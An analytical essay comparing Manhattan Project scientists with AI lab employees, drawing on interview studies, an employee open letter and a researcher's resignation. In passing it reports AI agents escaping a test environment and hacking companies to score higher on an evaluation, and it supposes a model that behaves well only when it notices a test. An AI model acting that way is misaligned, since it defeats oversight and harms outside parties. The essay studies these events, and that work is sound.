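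When Feynman stopped thinking about the bomb, he was ignoring a danger to people in a distant enemy country. It ought to be harder for an AI researcher to stop thinking about extinction, because that danger extends to her own family. The deterrence argument doesn't apply easily to AI either, because a nuclear weapon can deter a war without being fired, while a lab makes its money by having people use its models.

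War, secrecy and coercion explain less about AI researchers than about weapons scientists. Rotblat thought that morality gets "thrown overboard once military action starts", but AI researchers are not working in wartime. A lab employee can resign and immediately publish her reasons, and more than a thousand have signed an open letter without leaving. Rivalry with China is the closest parallel to a wartime enemy. Alibek's case shows why anyone who builds dangerous technology in response to a rival should want good evidence of what that rival is doing.

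The more ordinary parts of the Los Alamos story apply best to AI research. Feynman and Wilson describe absorbing work, admired colleagues, a deadline and a strong wish to see the project succeed. A pretraining team has all of these without a war. Feynman and Wilson also failed to reconsider their work when Germany surrendered, though the news was in every newspaper. A researcher who stays at an AI lab because it is careful will get no such clear signal if it stops being careful.

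A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)*, suggests deciding in advance when to leave a project. For any project that raises ethical doubts or will take at least three months of full-time work, its writer plans to list what would definitely make them leave and what would make them seriously consider it. One warning sign on the list is an organisation closing off important sources of criticism. Rotblat could tell when to leave because he had joined for a specific reason that could stop applying.

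### The limits of memory

Most of these accounts were given decades after the events, and their details are unreliable. Wilson said in the documentary that 30 to 50 people attended his meeting, but in the interview he said about 20. The documentary places the meeting after Germany's surrender, but in the interview he remembered a very cold building and dated the meeting between January and April. Robert Oppenheimer did not say his famous line, "Now I am become death, the destroyer of worlds", at the test, as the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out. In 1960 he said that it had come to his mind. His brother, who was lying beside him, thought they had simply said "it worked".

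Hindsight can also change what people think their attitude was. In 1954 Oppenheimer testified that he didn't think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. In 1960 he remembered one man who had begged on principle not to come to Los Alamos, but had to because he was in uniform. He must have meant Norris Bradbury, because he added that the man had directed the laboratory ever since. But a comment on Slashdot quotes Bradbury as saying that some people "claim to have wondered" about the future of mankind at the time of the test, and that he hadn't: "We were at war, and the damned thing worked." Perhaps Oppenheimer misremembered, or Bradbury changed his mind after he arrived or preferred to sound unsentimental.

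Confessions are not necessarily more reliable than excuses. Feynman called his own conduct immoral, but failing to think may be easier to admit than having thought about it and wanted to see the explosion. He also said that the mathematician John von Neumann had taught him at Los Alamos that he need not be responsible for the world he was in, and that this "active irresponsibility" had made him happy ever since. Yet just after the war he would watch people building a bridge and think it pointless, because he expected bombs to destroy everything soon. His wife had recently died, which may partly explain his gloom. Even so, he seems to have felt a lot of fear and little guilt, which resembles what some AI researchers now express in public.

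Veterans also describe the past in ways that fit what they now believe. Time's *What the Physicist Saw* describes a Los Alamos reunion at which the physicist Isidor Rabi said that scientists had given the power of the bomb to people not responsible enough to have it. Harold Agnew, who had flown on the Hiroshima mission, told the same audience that the Japanese "bloody well deserved" it.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of accounts from most of the people involved. Los Alamos had about 6,000 inhabitants by 1944, and the best-known recollections come from a few dozen of them, mostly famous physicists whom interviewers sought out. Scientists who had no doubts in 1945 or later had little reason to write about their consciences. If Rotblat was right that most scientists had no scruples about the work, the surviving accounts exaggerate how much the builders agonised. But people who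 were ashamed may also have kept quiet, which would bias the accounts in the opposite direction.

Letters from the time avoid some of these problems. In July 1945, a month before Hiroshima, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to Szilard from Los Alamos, declining to sign the petition. He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing" his conscience and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. Hindsight about the bombing could not have shaped this account. Teller had noticed what he was doing and why, and he then spent much of his career on the hydrogen bomb.

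## What interviews with AI developers have found

Since 2019, several teams of social scientists have asked AI developers, while they were still in their jobs, what harm their work could do and whose job it is to prevent it. Most weapons scientists explained their motives much later, though Edward Teller described his while he was still working on the bomb. Most of the AI developers did not work at frontier labs, and they talked about biased or inaccurate software, not extinction. But they had a smaller version of the same problem, because many thought their product could hurt someone and went on building it.

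### Forty developers of health-care software

Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, interviewed 40 people in the United States who worked on predictive software for health care. Such software might flag patients who probably have a certain illness, or help an insurer decide which claims to pay. The team chose 15 organisations of different types and sizes and contacted 76 people. Sixteen of the 40 who took part were senior managers. Each interview lasted an hour and covered the software's benefits, its possible harms and how governments should regulate it.

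Developers who mentioned responsibility did so without being asked directly about it. By the team's count, 70% of the developers made at least one statement that showed moral engagement, but most of these statements showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer developers accepted some responsibility for the issue or connected it with their own values, and few described doing anything to prevent harm.

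Those who did act tended to control some technical detail. One developer explained that software for judging insurance claims needs a threshold, and that the insurer will refuse valid claims if it is too strict or pay invalid ones if it is too lax. Managers rarely understood this, so the data scientist could choose the threshold, and this developer preferred to err towards paying. Another developer's team had persuaded colleagues not to build a model around costs. But a third, who worried that genetic data might reach the people who set insurance premiums, did not know how to prevent it. A fourth said with resignation that "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do".

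Nichol and colleagues also found eight kinds of statement that played down the harm or the speaker's responsibility for it. These overlap with Bandura's eight mechanisms but are not the same. The right-hand column gives invented equivalents for a frontier lab.

| What the health-care developers said | What a frontier lab employee might say |
|---|---|
| The risks are no different in other fields | "Every powerful technology is dangerous." |
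| Doctors' unaided judgement is worse | "People are running the world badly already." |
| The benefits justify the risks | "AI will cure diseases." |
| Other kinds of AI have this problem | "Other labs are the reckless ones." |
| The clinician makes the final decision | "A person signs off on what the model does." |
| Any harm comes from how people use it | "Our terms forbid dangerous uses." |
| It isn't my job | "The safety team handles that." |
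| Regulation prevents harm | "The government would stop us if it weren't safe." |

Some of these reasons are much better in a hospital than they would be at a frontier lab. A doctor can examine the patient and ignore the software, but nobody can check every step of a model that works unsupervised for hours. Blaming users doesn't help either if the fear is that the model will act against everyone's wishes.

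Any of the eight statements could also be true. Nichol and colleagues wrote that the statements resembled moral disengagement, but made no claim about what was going on in the developers' minds.

They also reported almost no overlap between the developers who made engaged statements and those who made disengaged ones, but their quotations make the division look less clean. Of the eight developers they quote to illustrate disengagement, two also appear among their examples of moral awareness. One is the developer who was resigned to what companies do. The other said that they probably wouldn't work at their company if they didn't think patients would benefit. This developer and some colleagues had raised a possible misuse with the company, and felt all right about continuing because federal law prohibited that misuse. That sounds more like accepting an answer to a worry, perhaps too easily,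 than like switching off one's conscience.

Regulation reassured a developer in an older study too. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI. All six said it was useful to take ethics into account, but that their development practices did not. The one who worked on medical software said that strict rules made the team think about ethics "even less", because the rules had already dealt with it. Vakkuri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that regulation raises developers' awareness of ethics.

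Six people are too few to support any general conclusion, and their unanimous "no" probably exaggerates how much the companies neglected ethics. It mainly meant that the companies had no formal method for dealing with ethics. All five companies were concerned about whether their developers could understand how the systems worked, and three had taken clear steps to help them do so.

Nichol and colleagues cite later interviews by the same Finnish group, in which developers said that a project carried no responsibility while it was "just a prototype". A pretraining researcher could say the same of an unreleased model, but this would be a poor excuse if her colleagues were already using the model to help build its successor.

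### Knowing about a risk without the power to act

Other interviewers thought developers' main problem was a lack of power. Alessia Vlasceanu, a doctoral researcher, interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many described safeguards they wanted to build but felt unable to. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers told her they were under pressure to meet deadlines, their companies rewarded speed over rigour, and raising concerns damaged people's careers. The university's announcement does not give the number of interviews, and the team plans a larger survey to test the findings.

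*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* describes in more detail how a company can employ people to prevent harm and still leave them powerless. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, all but four of them with people who specialised in AI ethics, mostly at technology companies. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Colleagues were rarely hostile. One interviewee said that everybody was happy to help. But three features of the companies kept getting in the way:

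- Launches came first, so teams often left a problem alone if fixing it would delay a product.
- The companies rewarded what they could measure, and it is hard to measure a harm that did not happen.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the ethics workers relied on. A manager whom someone had spent months winning over might move to another team.

The study describes the result as "decoupling", a sociological term for a gap between an organisation's official policy, what its staff do and what their work achieves. For example, a head teacher may announce a plan for better lessons but rarely be in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they all do, the children may learn no more than before.

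Both of these failures could happen at a frontier lab. Suppose a lab promises to test every new model for signs that it would resist its developers. If the lab skips the test because a launch is late, employees can see that it broke its promise and can complain. But the lab could also run every test it promised and get a worthless result, because the model behaves well whenever it notices a test. Everyone would have done their job, and nobody would have an obvious reason to object. The sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell think that faithful but ineffective compliance is more common when outcomes are hard to measure, and a reduction in the chance of human extinction is extremely hard to measure.

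The ethics workers had little support from management, so they had to rely on persuasion, and those who pressed a point took a personal risk. The risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is partly meant to protect. The interviewer contacted more than 150 people to get her 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or their company lawyers' advice, and four of those who agreed would not let her record them, which suggests that speaking was risky. Nobody knows whether the people who refused had worse experiences than those she interviewed or had little to complain about.

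*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing shares in their company. The 82% figure is weak evidence because the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so it would count someone who failed to correct an exaggerated sales claim. The agency also published the results on its own blog, and "AI workers" could include almost anyone in the industry.

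They may still have been worried despite their silence. In the same survey, 72% said they would support some kind of pause in making AI more capable. If anything like that is true of a frontier lab, a meeting there could resemble the smoke-filled room experiment, with each person reassured by the others' calm.

### Not knowing who is responsible

Many developers also find it hard to say who ought to act. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified four difficulties: keeping up with the news, explaining AI to people outside one's own group, weighing competing goals, and assigning responsibility for AI's effects on society. In earlier interviews, Orr and Davis likewise found that AI practitioners easily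 recognised the harm their work could do but struggled to say who was responsible for it.

These findings are weaker evidence for diffusion of responsibility than they may seem. A developer might not know how to divide the blame between her employer, its customers and the government, yet still worry about her own share. To test whether sharing the work changes how responsible developers feel, someone would have to ask them and compare the answers of those who work alone with those of developers in large teams.

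### Stress at the labs and the AI Security Institute

Reports about people closer to frontier AI describe a lot of distress. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties. According to a Korean summary by 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), the newspaper spoke to four people familiar with the matter, who cited the intense testing before each model's release and how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

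Jacob Coxon told the BBC that his former colleagues at Anthropic were frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted a February 2026 X post by Hieu Pham, who worked at OpenAI: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." The word "finally" suggests that Pham had known the argument for some time before it affected him, much as Yoshua Bengio had.

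This distress is weak evidence of cognitive dissonance, because the theory can explain a calm researcher, who has reduced her dissonance, as easily as a miserable one, who hasn't yet. The distress does count against the idea that these people have talked themselves out of their fears. But it can't tell us much about their colleagues, because newspapers rarely write about engineers who are untroubled by their work.

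Distress is evidence of dissonance only if it comes from a conflict between people's beliefs and their actions. Staff at the AI Security Institute test frontier models that other organisations build, which is roughly what someone who fears AI might be expected to do, so their work hardly conflicts with their beliefs. Some of them were still badly affected, but fear and long hours would explain that without any dissonance, and the same could be true of many people at the labs. Anxiety and exhaustion are also common in other demanding research jobs, so a few cases of sick leave don't show that working on AI is unusually harmful.

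Some of the unhappiness at labs comes from AI taking over the work rather than from fear of extinction. Huxiu's *AI员工引发知识工作者的存在性危机* (2026), a Chinese article about AI and the loss of meaning at work, quotes an Anthropic employee who was troubled by how much of the job Claude now did. When things went well, the employee felt that nothing they did mattered. When things broke, they no longer understood why, and realised that they didn't know what they were doing. The article also reports that many more technology workers in Silicon Valley are seeking therapy for despair about AI. Some of them fear that what they are building will harm people, and are uneasy that their companies have too few restraints. Their unease is closer to dissonance, though people in therapy are not a representative sample of workers.

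The reports also leave open whether anyone feels guilty. Coxon used the word "frightened", which fits dissonance no better than it fits the view that researchers stay afraid but quiet their consciences. A study could help separate fear from dissonance by comparing two groups who put the risk at 10% and work equally long hours, one training frontier models and the other testing them for a government. If both groups were equally distressed, fear would be the simpler explanation. If those training the models were much more distressed, their own contribution to the risk would probably be part of the reason.

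### Disengagement, lack of power, or both

The interviews suggest that both disengagement and lack of power are common, but they can't show how much each matters. Whom the researchers chose to interview probably affected what they found. People who take jobs in AI ethics already care about the subject, so it isn't surprising that the 25 interviews with them found obstacles more than indifference. Nichol and colleagues interviewed ordinary developers and managers and found more of a mixture of the two.

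Claims of powerlessness are also hard to take at face value. An engineer with no authority could truthfully say "I would fix it if they let me," but an engineer with some authority might say the same thing to avoid blame, which would be displacement of responsibility. The developer who set the threshold for insurance claims had real power over people's lives, and another developer with the same job might have told an interviewer that management makes the decisions.

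Comparing senior managers with junior staff can partly test whether lack of power is the main problem. If it is, senior managers should describe acting against harm much more often. Nichol and colleagues' sample included 16 senior managers, enough for a rough comparison, but they said they did not know whether a person's role was related to being engaged or disengaged. They planned to study this with a larger sample.

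Powerlessness may also lead to disengagement. An engineer who objects to three product launches and is overruled each time may stop raising concerns, and after a few years she may stop noticing anything to be concerned about. *Excuses, excuses*, a philosophical article, makes the related claim that the industry depends on developers but sidelines them as moral agents, which encourages them not to think about their responsibilities. No interview study has tested whether developers disengage in this way over time, because each team spoke to its participants only once or compared different people at different times.

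In almost every group studied, many developers recognised the harm, but relatively few described doing anything about it. This counts against the idea that developers simply fail to see the harm. It also counts against the view that people change their beliefs to fit their work, at least when the harm is as easy to understand as a wrongly refused insurance claim.

### What the interviews leave out

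It is hard to know how much of this applies to frontier labs. A health-care developer who worries about bias can often reduce it by collecting better data or adjusting a threshold, and can keep selling the product. An employee who thinks the next model might kill everyone may believe that the only solution is not to train it. That is much more to ask of an employer, so she might feel more powerless. On the other hand, a sought-after pretraining researcher can find another job quickly and has more influence over her employer than most engineers do. Nichol's interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, when few developers had reason to think that their software might be dangerous in this way.

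A study to fill this gap would need the labs' cooperation. An independent team would draw a random sample of a few hundred employees from the staff lists of several labs, including people in capabilities, safety and other roles. The labs would waive their confidentiality agreements for the interviews and would not learn who said what. For comparison, the team would also follow people who turned down offers from the same labs.

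Social scientists at a German research cluster interviewed 21 basic AI researchers about responsibility. They held the interviews in project groups, some of which could include both doctoral students and their professors, and acknowledged that a student might speak less freely in front of a supervisor. An engineer at an AI lab might be just as reluctant to say in front of her manager that she thinks the company should stop, so interviewers should see people one at a time.

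Every six months, the interviewers would ask each person the same five questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how much they would blame themselves if it happened, what they could do to prevent it, what they have done since the last interview, and what would make them leave. They would keep interviewing people who resigned. They would also check some answers against company records, for example to see whether a concern someone says they raised reached the people who approved the launch.

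The four views predict different results. If beliefs change to fit the work, employees' risk estimates should fall after they join, relative to those of people who turned the job down. If employees' consciences become less sensitive, their estimates should hold steady while they blame themselves less. If large organisations leave no one feeling responsible, employees should blame themselves more once they are promoted to a job with the power to stop a launch. If staying is a considered choice, employees should leave when the conditions for quitting that they named at the start are met.

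## What letters, resignations and risk estimates reveal about lab employees

Researchers can study what lab employees do in public without the lab's permission. In July 2026 more than a thousand lab employees signed an open letter about slowing AI down, and six weeks later one signatory, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly explained why. Such conduct can be better evidence than an interview, because the person may face consequences for it. But people sign and resign for several reasons, and those who do are not typical of their colleagues.

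### The letter and who signed it

The signatories of the letter, published on 28 July, wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The blogger thezvi emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

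A week earlier, OpenAI had given them a new reason to worry when it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

On the first day 1,134 people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, 867 by name and 267 anonymously:

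| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided slightly later counts of signatories by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some signatories work elsewhere in Google. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. That fits Samuel Marks's claim that they worry more, but the organisers also seem to have focused on recruiting them.

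At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, employees who signed the letter were agreeing with their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had helped shape the wording. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, perhaps because they worried about how the public or future employers would react.

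It is also hard to tell from a signature how afraid someone is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in his comment that he did not think the pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both could sign because the letter's drafters had avoided describing the danger in detail. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines replacing humanity. He also pointed out that if experts disagreed this badly about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. The letter's vague wording looks like Bandura's euphemistic labelling, though thezvi thinks it was deliberate and sensible because plainer wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

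### Where the commenters placed responsibility

Seventy of the signatories added public comments. The table below gives rough counts of where they placed responsibility for the danger or for dealing with it. Some comments fit two rows and many fit none.

| Responsibility lies with | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | About 20 | Jon Wolverton, Google: labs are "constrained by competition to minimize their work on catastrophic risks" |
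| Governments or an international agreement | About 25 | Francesca Surraco, Anthropic: "We need binding regulatory oversight" |
| The writer's own company | 1 | Swante Scholz, Google: "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" |
| The writer, as one individual among others | 1 | Mathieu Lariviere, Meta: "Every individual has a responsibility" |

Even Scholz's criticism of Google is about its part in a race, and Lariviere was writing about everyone, not his own job. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, came closest to describing a personal contribution. He explained that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that this had greatly sped up progress. He concluded that it would be prudent to have the ability to slow down. None of the 70 wrote that they themselves should stop, or named a circumstance in which they would.

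The letter was a request to a government, so these 70 signatories naturally wrote about governments rather than their own part in the danger. Most also used their own names on a page that their managers would read, so someone who had agonised for a year over whether to resign would have had good reason to leave that out. The comments count against the view that researchers lower their risk estimates until the work feels safe, at least for the people who wrote them. They do little to show whether those people were untroubled by their work or had thought it through and chosen to continue.

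### Whether "no one can stop alone" is an excuse

Most of the commenters who blamed competition said, in some form, that no lab can stop unless the others do. Axios calls this the classic prisoner's dilemma, and how good an excuse it is depends partly on whether the labs are actually in one.

Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to race or slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does best by racing while its rival slows down. In an assurance game, it does best if both slow down, perhaps because its executives fear that a race could kill them.

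| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: the lab slows | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: the lab races | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: the lab slows | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: the lab races | 3 | 2 |

Slowing down alone is the worst outcome for the lab in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so the commenters' claim could be true in either. If the rival slows down, the lab keeps racing in the prisoner's dilemma unless enforcement stops it, but in the assurance game it slows down too once it trusts that the rival has.

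An executive who says "we would stop if they did" is claiming to be in an assurance game. That claim could in principle be tested. If rivals accepted a pause that outsiders could verify and the executive still found a reason to carry on, competition would not have been the real reason for continuing.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is more accurate than the claim by Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic that "We can't do this unless everyone does." A lab can evidently stop for a while by itself, since Altman said that the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause was short, and Nolan reported that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Labs have good reason to doubt that a long pause by one company would make the world safer, and they would certainly lose money by it.

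The claim is partly an accurate account of a coordination problem. But it doesn't show that a particular lab has to race as fast as it does, and still less that a particular engineer has to help. Someone who uses it to justify either is displacing responsibility. Coxon told Axios that people in the industry sometimes have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI or China, which they use to justify pushing ahead. Someone who sincerely thinks the race is the problem should be doing something about it, and signing a letter that asks for a way out is at least a start.

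### How a letter changes what colleagues know

Two of the commenters signed because the letter could help labs coordinate, a reason separate from persuading the government. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in China and the United States see that the others also want to slow down.

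A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it and knows that everyone else does too. Suppose 500 engineers at a lab would each support a slowdown if 300 colleagues did. If each thinks she is one of only a dozen, nobody speaks up, and each takes the others' silence as evidence that she is right. The same pluralistic ignorance kept people in their seats in the smoke-filled room experiment. An engineer could learn from a private survey that 500 people agree, but she might still wonder whether the others had seen the result or believed it. A public list removes that doubt because she can see the names and knows that the other people on the list can see them too.

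An anonymous signature adds to the total, but the engineer can't use it to find someone to talk to.

It is unclear how much the letter taught lab employees about their colleagues' views. An anonymous Anthropic employee commented that outsiders still suspect that AI's capabilities are marketing, and don't realise that people inside the companies are arguing over whether AI will advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". If that is right, Anthropic's staff already knew what their colleagues thought, and learned more from the letter about the other labs than about their own. They also learned only that others supported preparing for a slowdown, so anyone who privately wanted to stop training the next model would still not know how many people agreed. That person might even feel more alone, because nine out of ten people at Anthropic had not signed the letter, which made a much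 milder request.

Visible agreement can also mislead in the other direction. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) applied Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade to the reaction to Coxon's resignation. In such a cascade, a claim seems more plausible each time someone repeats it, even without new evidence. Some employees may have signed because Amodei had. But Kuran and Sunstein's account applies to true claims as well as false ones, so it is no reason to think the signatories are wrong.

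### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, then 27, appears on the first day's list as an Anthropic employee. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), he had come across Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* while at school. The book is about how AI could threaten humanity's existence. He later worked on pretraining for about three years, the last four months at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did.

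On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic staff had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to carry on quietly because "it's happening anyway" or to demand different conditions. "It's happening anyway" is the same displacement of responsibility that Geoffrey Hinton called "the normal excuse".

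In a post quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon also wrote that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". His colleagues did not dispute his account, though he was new enough that a critic could dismiss it as gossip. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "broadly accurate", Marks agreed with him, and Evan Hubinger gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction. Five days later Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

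They did not agree about what to do. Coxon thought the situation might call for a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had just published an essay saying that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo thinks that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is harsh, but the exchange does show that belief in the danger does not separate the people who leave from the people who stay. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the difference well, saying that Coxon and Hubinger both knew the argument that stopping would hand the lead to someone less worried, but only Hubinger thought it a good enough reason to keep working.

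Hubinger's safety job was also easier to justify than Coxon's. If staying is a considered choice, we would expect pretraining researchers who fear AI to leave first. The earlier resignations don't fully fit this prediction, since several of the best-known people who left worked on safety. Perhaps the most worried people choose safety jobs to begin with.

*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises an interview in which Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was cutting corners. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its promises, but he expected that it would eventually have to cut corners if the race went on.

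His case doesn't fit well with the view that people change their beliefs to suit their work, because he had met the argument years before and still accepted it after three years of working on pretraining. It doesn't fully refute that view, since nobody seems to have recorded what he thought the risk was in 2023 or 2025, and he might have stopped worrying for two years and started again. His case fits the other views better, but doesn't show which of them is right. He may have run out of excuses, or he may have weighed the same considerations each year and reached a different conclusion in September. His move to Anthropic could have been a first, less drastic attempt to bring his work into line with his fears, though he might equally have moved for the job itself.

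Jan Leike, who quit OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He now works at Anthropic and also signed the letter. He objected to one company's conduct, so joining another made sense. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril". In *Why I Left Anthropic* he thanked his colleagues and said he would enter a period of silence to rest and reflect. Unlike Leike, Coxon objected to the race itself, which changing employers would not solve, and The Next Web reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

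His post also got over 100 million views in a few days, compared with about six million for Leike's and one million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres in the meantime. The number of views doesn't measure how well founded the warning was.

### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Some sceptics have a simpler explanation, that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026). A reader of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog doubted the related charge that big labs want regulation to protect them from smaller rivals, because computing costs already keep most rivals out.

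Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". His best evidence is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. Employees must stay for six months before they own any, and he left after four. He told Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI more severely than Anthropic, which is unlikely to raise their price.

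Critics also found signs of planning. paddo reports that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. This suggests he had arranged publicity, but people with something to announce usually do, so it says little about whether he meant what he wrote.

Somebody who exaggerates a danger to sell a product should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon describes executives who sound more frightened in private. His account is evidence against the marketing theory, but not proof, because it rests on his word and on colleagues who agreed with it in general terms. The theory is also more plausible for companies than for employees. A firm could profit from publicity about its employees' sincere fears, and might let them speak for that reason.

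Newport is one of the fiercest critics, but he doesn't think the warnings are marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the labs are acting "outside market interest", since they could stop developing the riskiest kind of autonomous agent with almost no loss of revenue. He guesses that they continue because of an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. Their fears would then be sincere but not explained by evidence. This debunking argument also assumes that these people would believe in the danger whatever the evidence. Newport may also underestimate how much the same abilities improve the ordinary coding agents that customers pay for.

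Forlini (2026) made a different complaint, that Coxon had failed to tell the public what to do about any of this. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and told WIRED, Gonzales's source, that Anthropic and OpenAI could begin by agreeing to restrict AI that improves itself, but neither is something a worried reader could do right away.

### What each view predicts for risk estimates

The four views predict different changes in risk estimates over a career, but letters and resignations are single events. "Outsiders" here means similar people who never worked at a lab.

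| View | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs change to fit the work | Same as outsiders | Falls relative to outsiders, mostly after the decision to join | Rises again, perhaps above outsiders' estimates |
| Fears stay and the conscience goes quiet | Often high | Stays level with outsiders, while self-blame falls | Estimate hardly moves, but self-blame may return |
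| No one feels responsible | Any level | Stays level with outsiders, while self-blame depends on the person's role | Estimate hardly moves |
| Staying is a considered choice | Any level, with reasons for joining | Moves with the evidence, as informed outsiders' estimates do | Moves with the evidence, and any sharp rise comes before the resignation |

It is easy to forget to compare employees' risk estimates with those of outsiders. Suppose a researcher joins a lab when she puts the risk at 10%, and a friend with the same estimate turns down a similar job. Models then start breaking out of their test environments, and two years later she says 12% and he says 20%. Because her estimate has risen, she seems to be a counterexample to the view that lab employees play down the risk to justify their work, but her estimate is now eight points lower than his. Dissonance reduction could explain the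 gap, but so could her knowledge of the lab's safeguards, if she has seen some that he hasn't.

The last column is also easy to misread. A leaver's risk estimate may rise because she no longer needs to defend her work, or because she now needs to defend leaving it. To tell which, someone would have to ask for her estimate before she decided to leave.

A lab's average risk estimate can't replace such records, because it depends on who chooses to join and who chooses to leave. If half of a lab's 100 employees put the risk at 20% and half at 2%, the average is 11%. If 30 of the worried half and 5 of the others resign over two years, the average among the remaining 65 is about 7.5%. The lab would seem to have made people complacent, even though nobody had changed their mind.

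Hiring can push the average the other way. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) describes a culture interview that all Anthropic applicants go through. One recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares fell to zero. A company that asks this will tend to hire people who take the danger seriously, along with some who recognize which answer the interviewer wants. A high average at Anthropic would then reflect recruitment more than the effect of working there on employees' beliefs.

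Public risk estimates can't show how working at a lab affects people's beliefs, because that would require repeated estimates from the same people. Hubinger, Neel Nanda and the other insiders whom journalists quote have mostly given one estimate each, at a time when their fears were in the news. AI Impacts' surveys of published researchers found a median estimate of 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the median could have stayed the same even if thousands of people had changed their estimates in opposite directions.

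### Writing down when to leave

An employee can make a useful record without waiting for a study by writing down what would make her leave. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, asks Anthropic's staff whether they can register in advance what evidence would make them leave.

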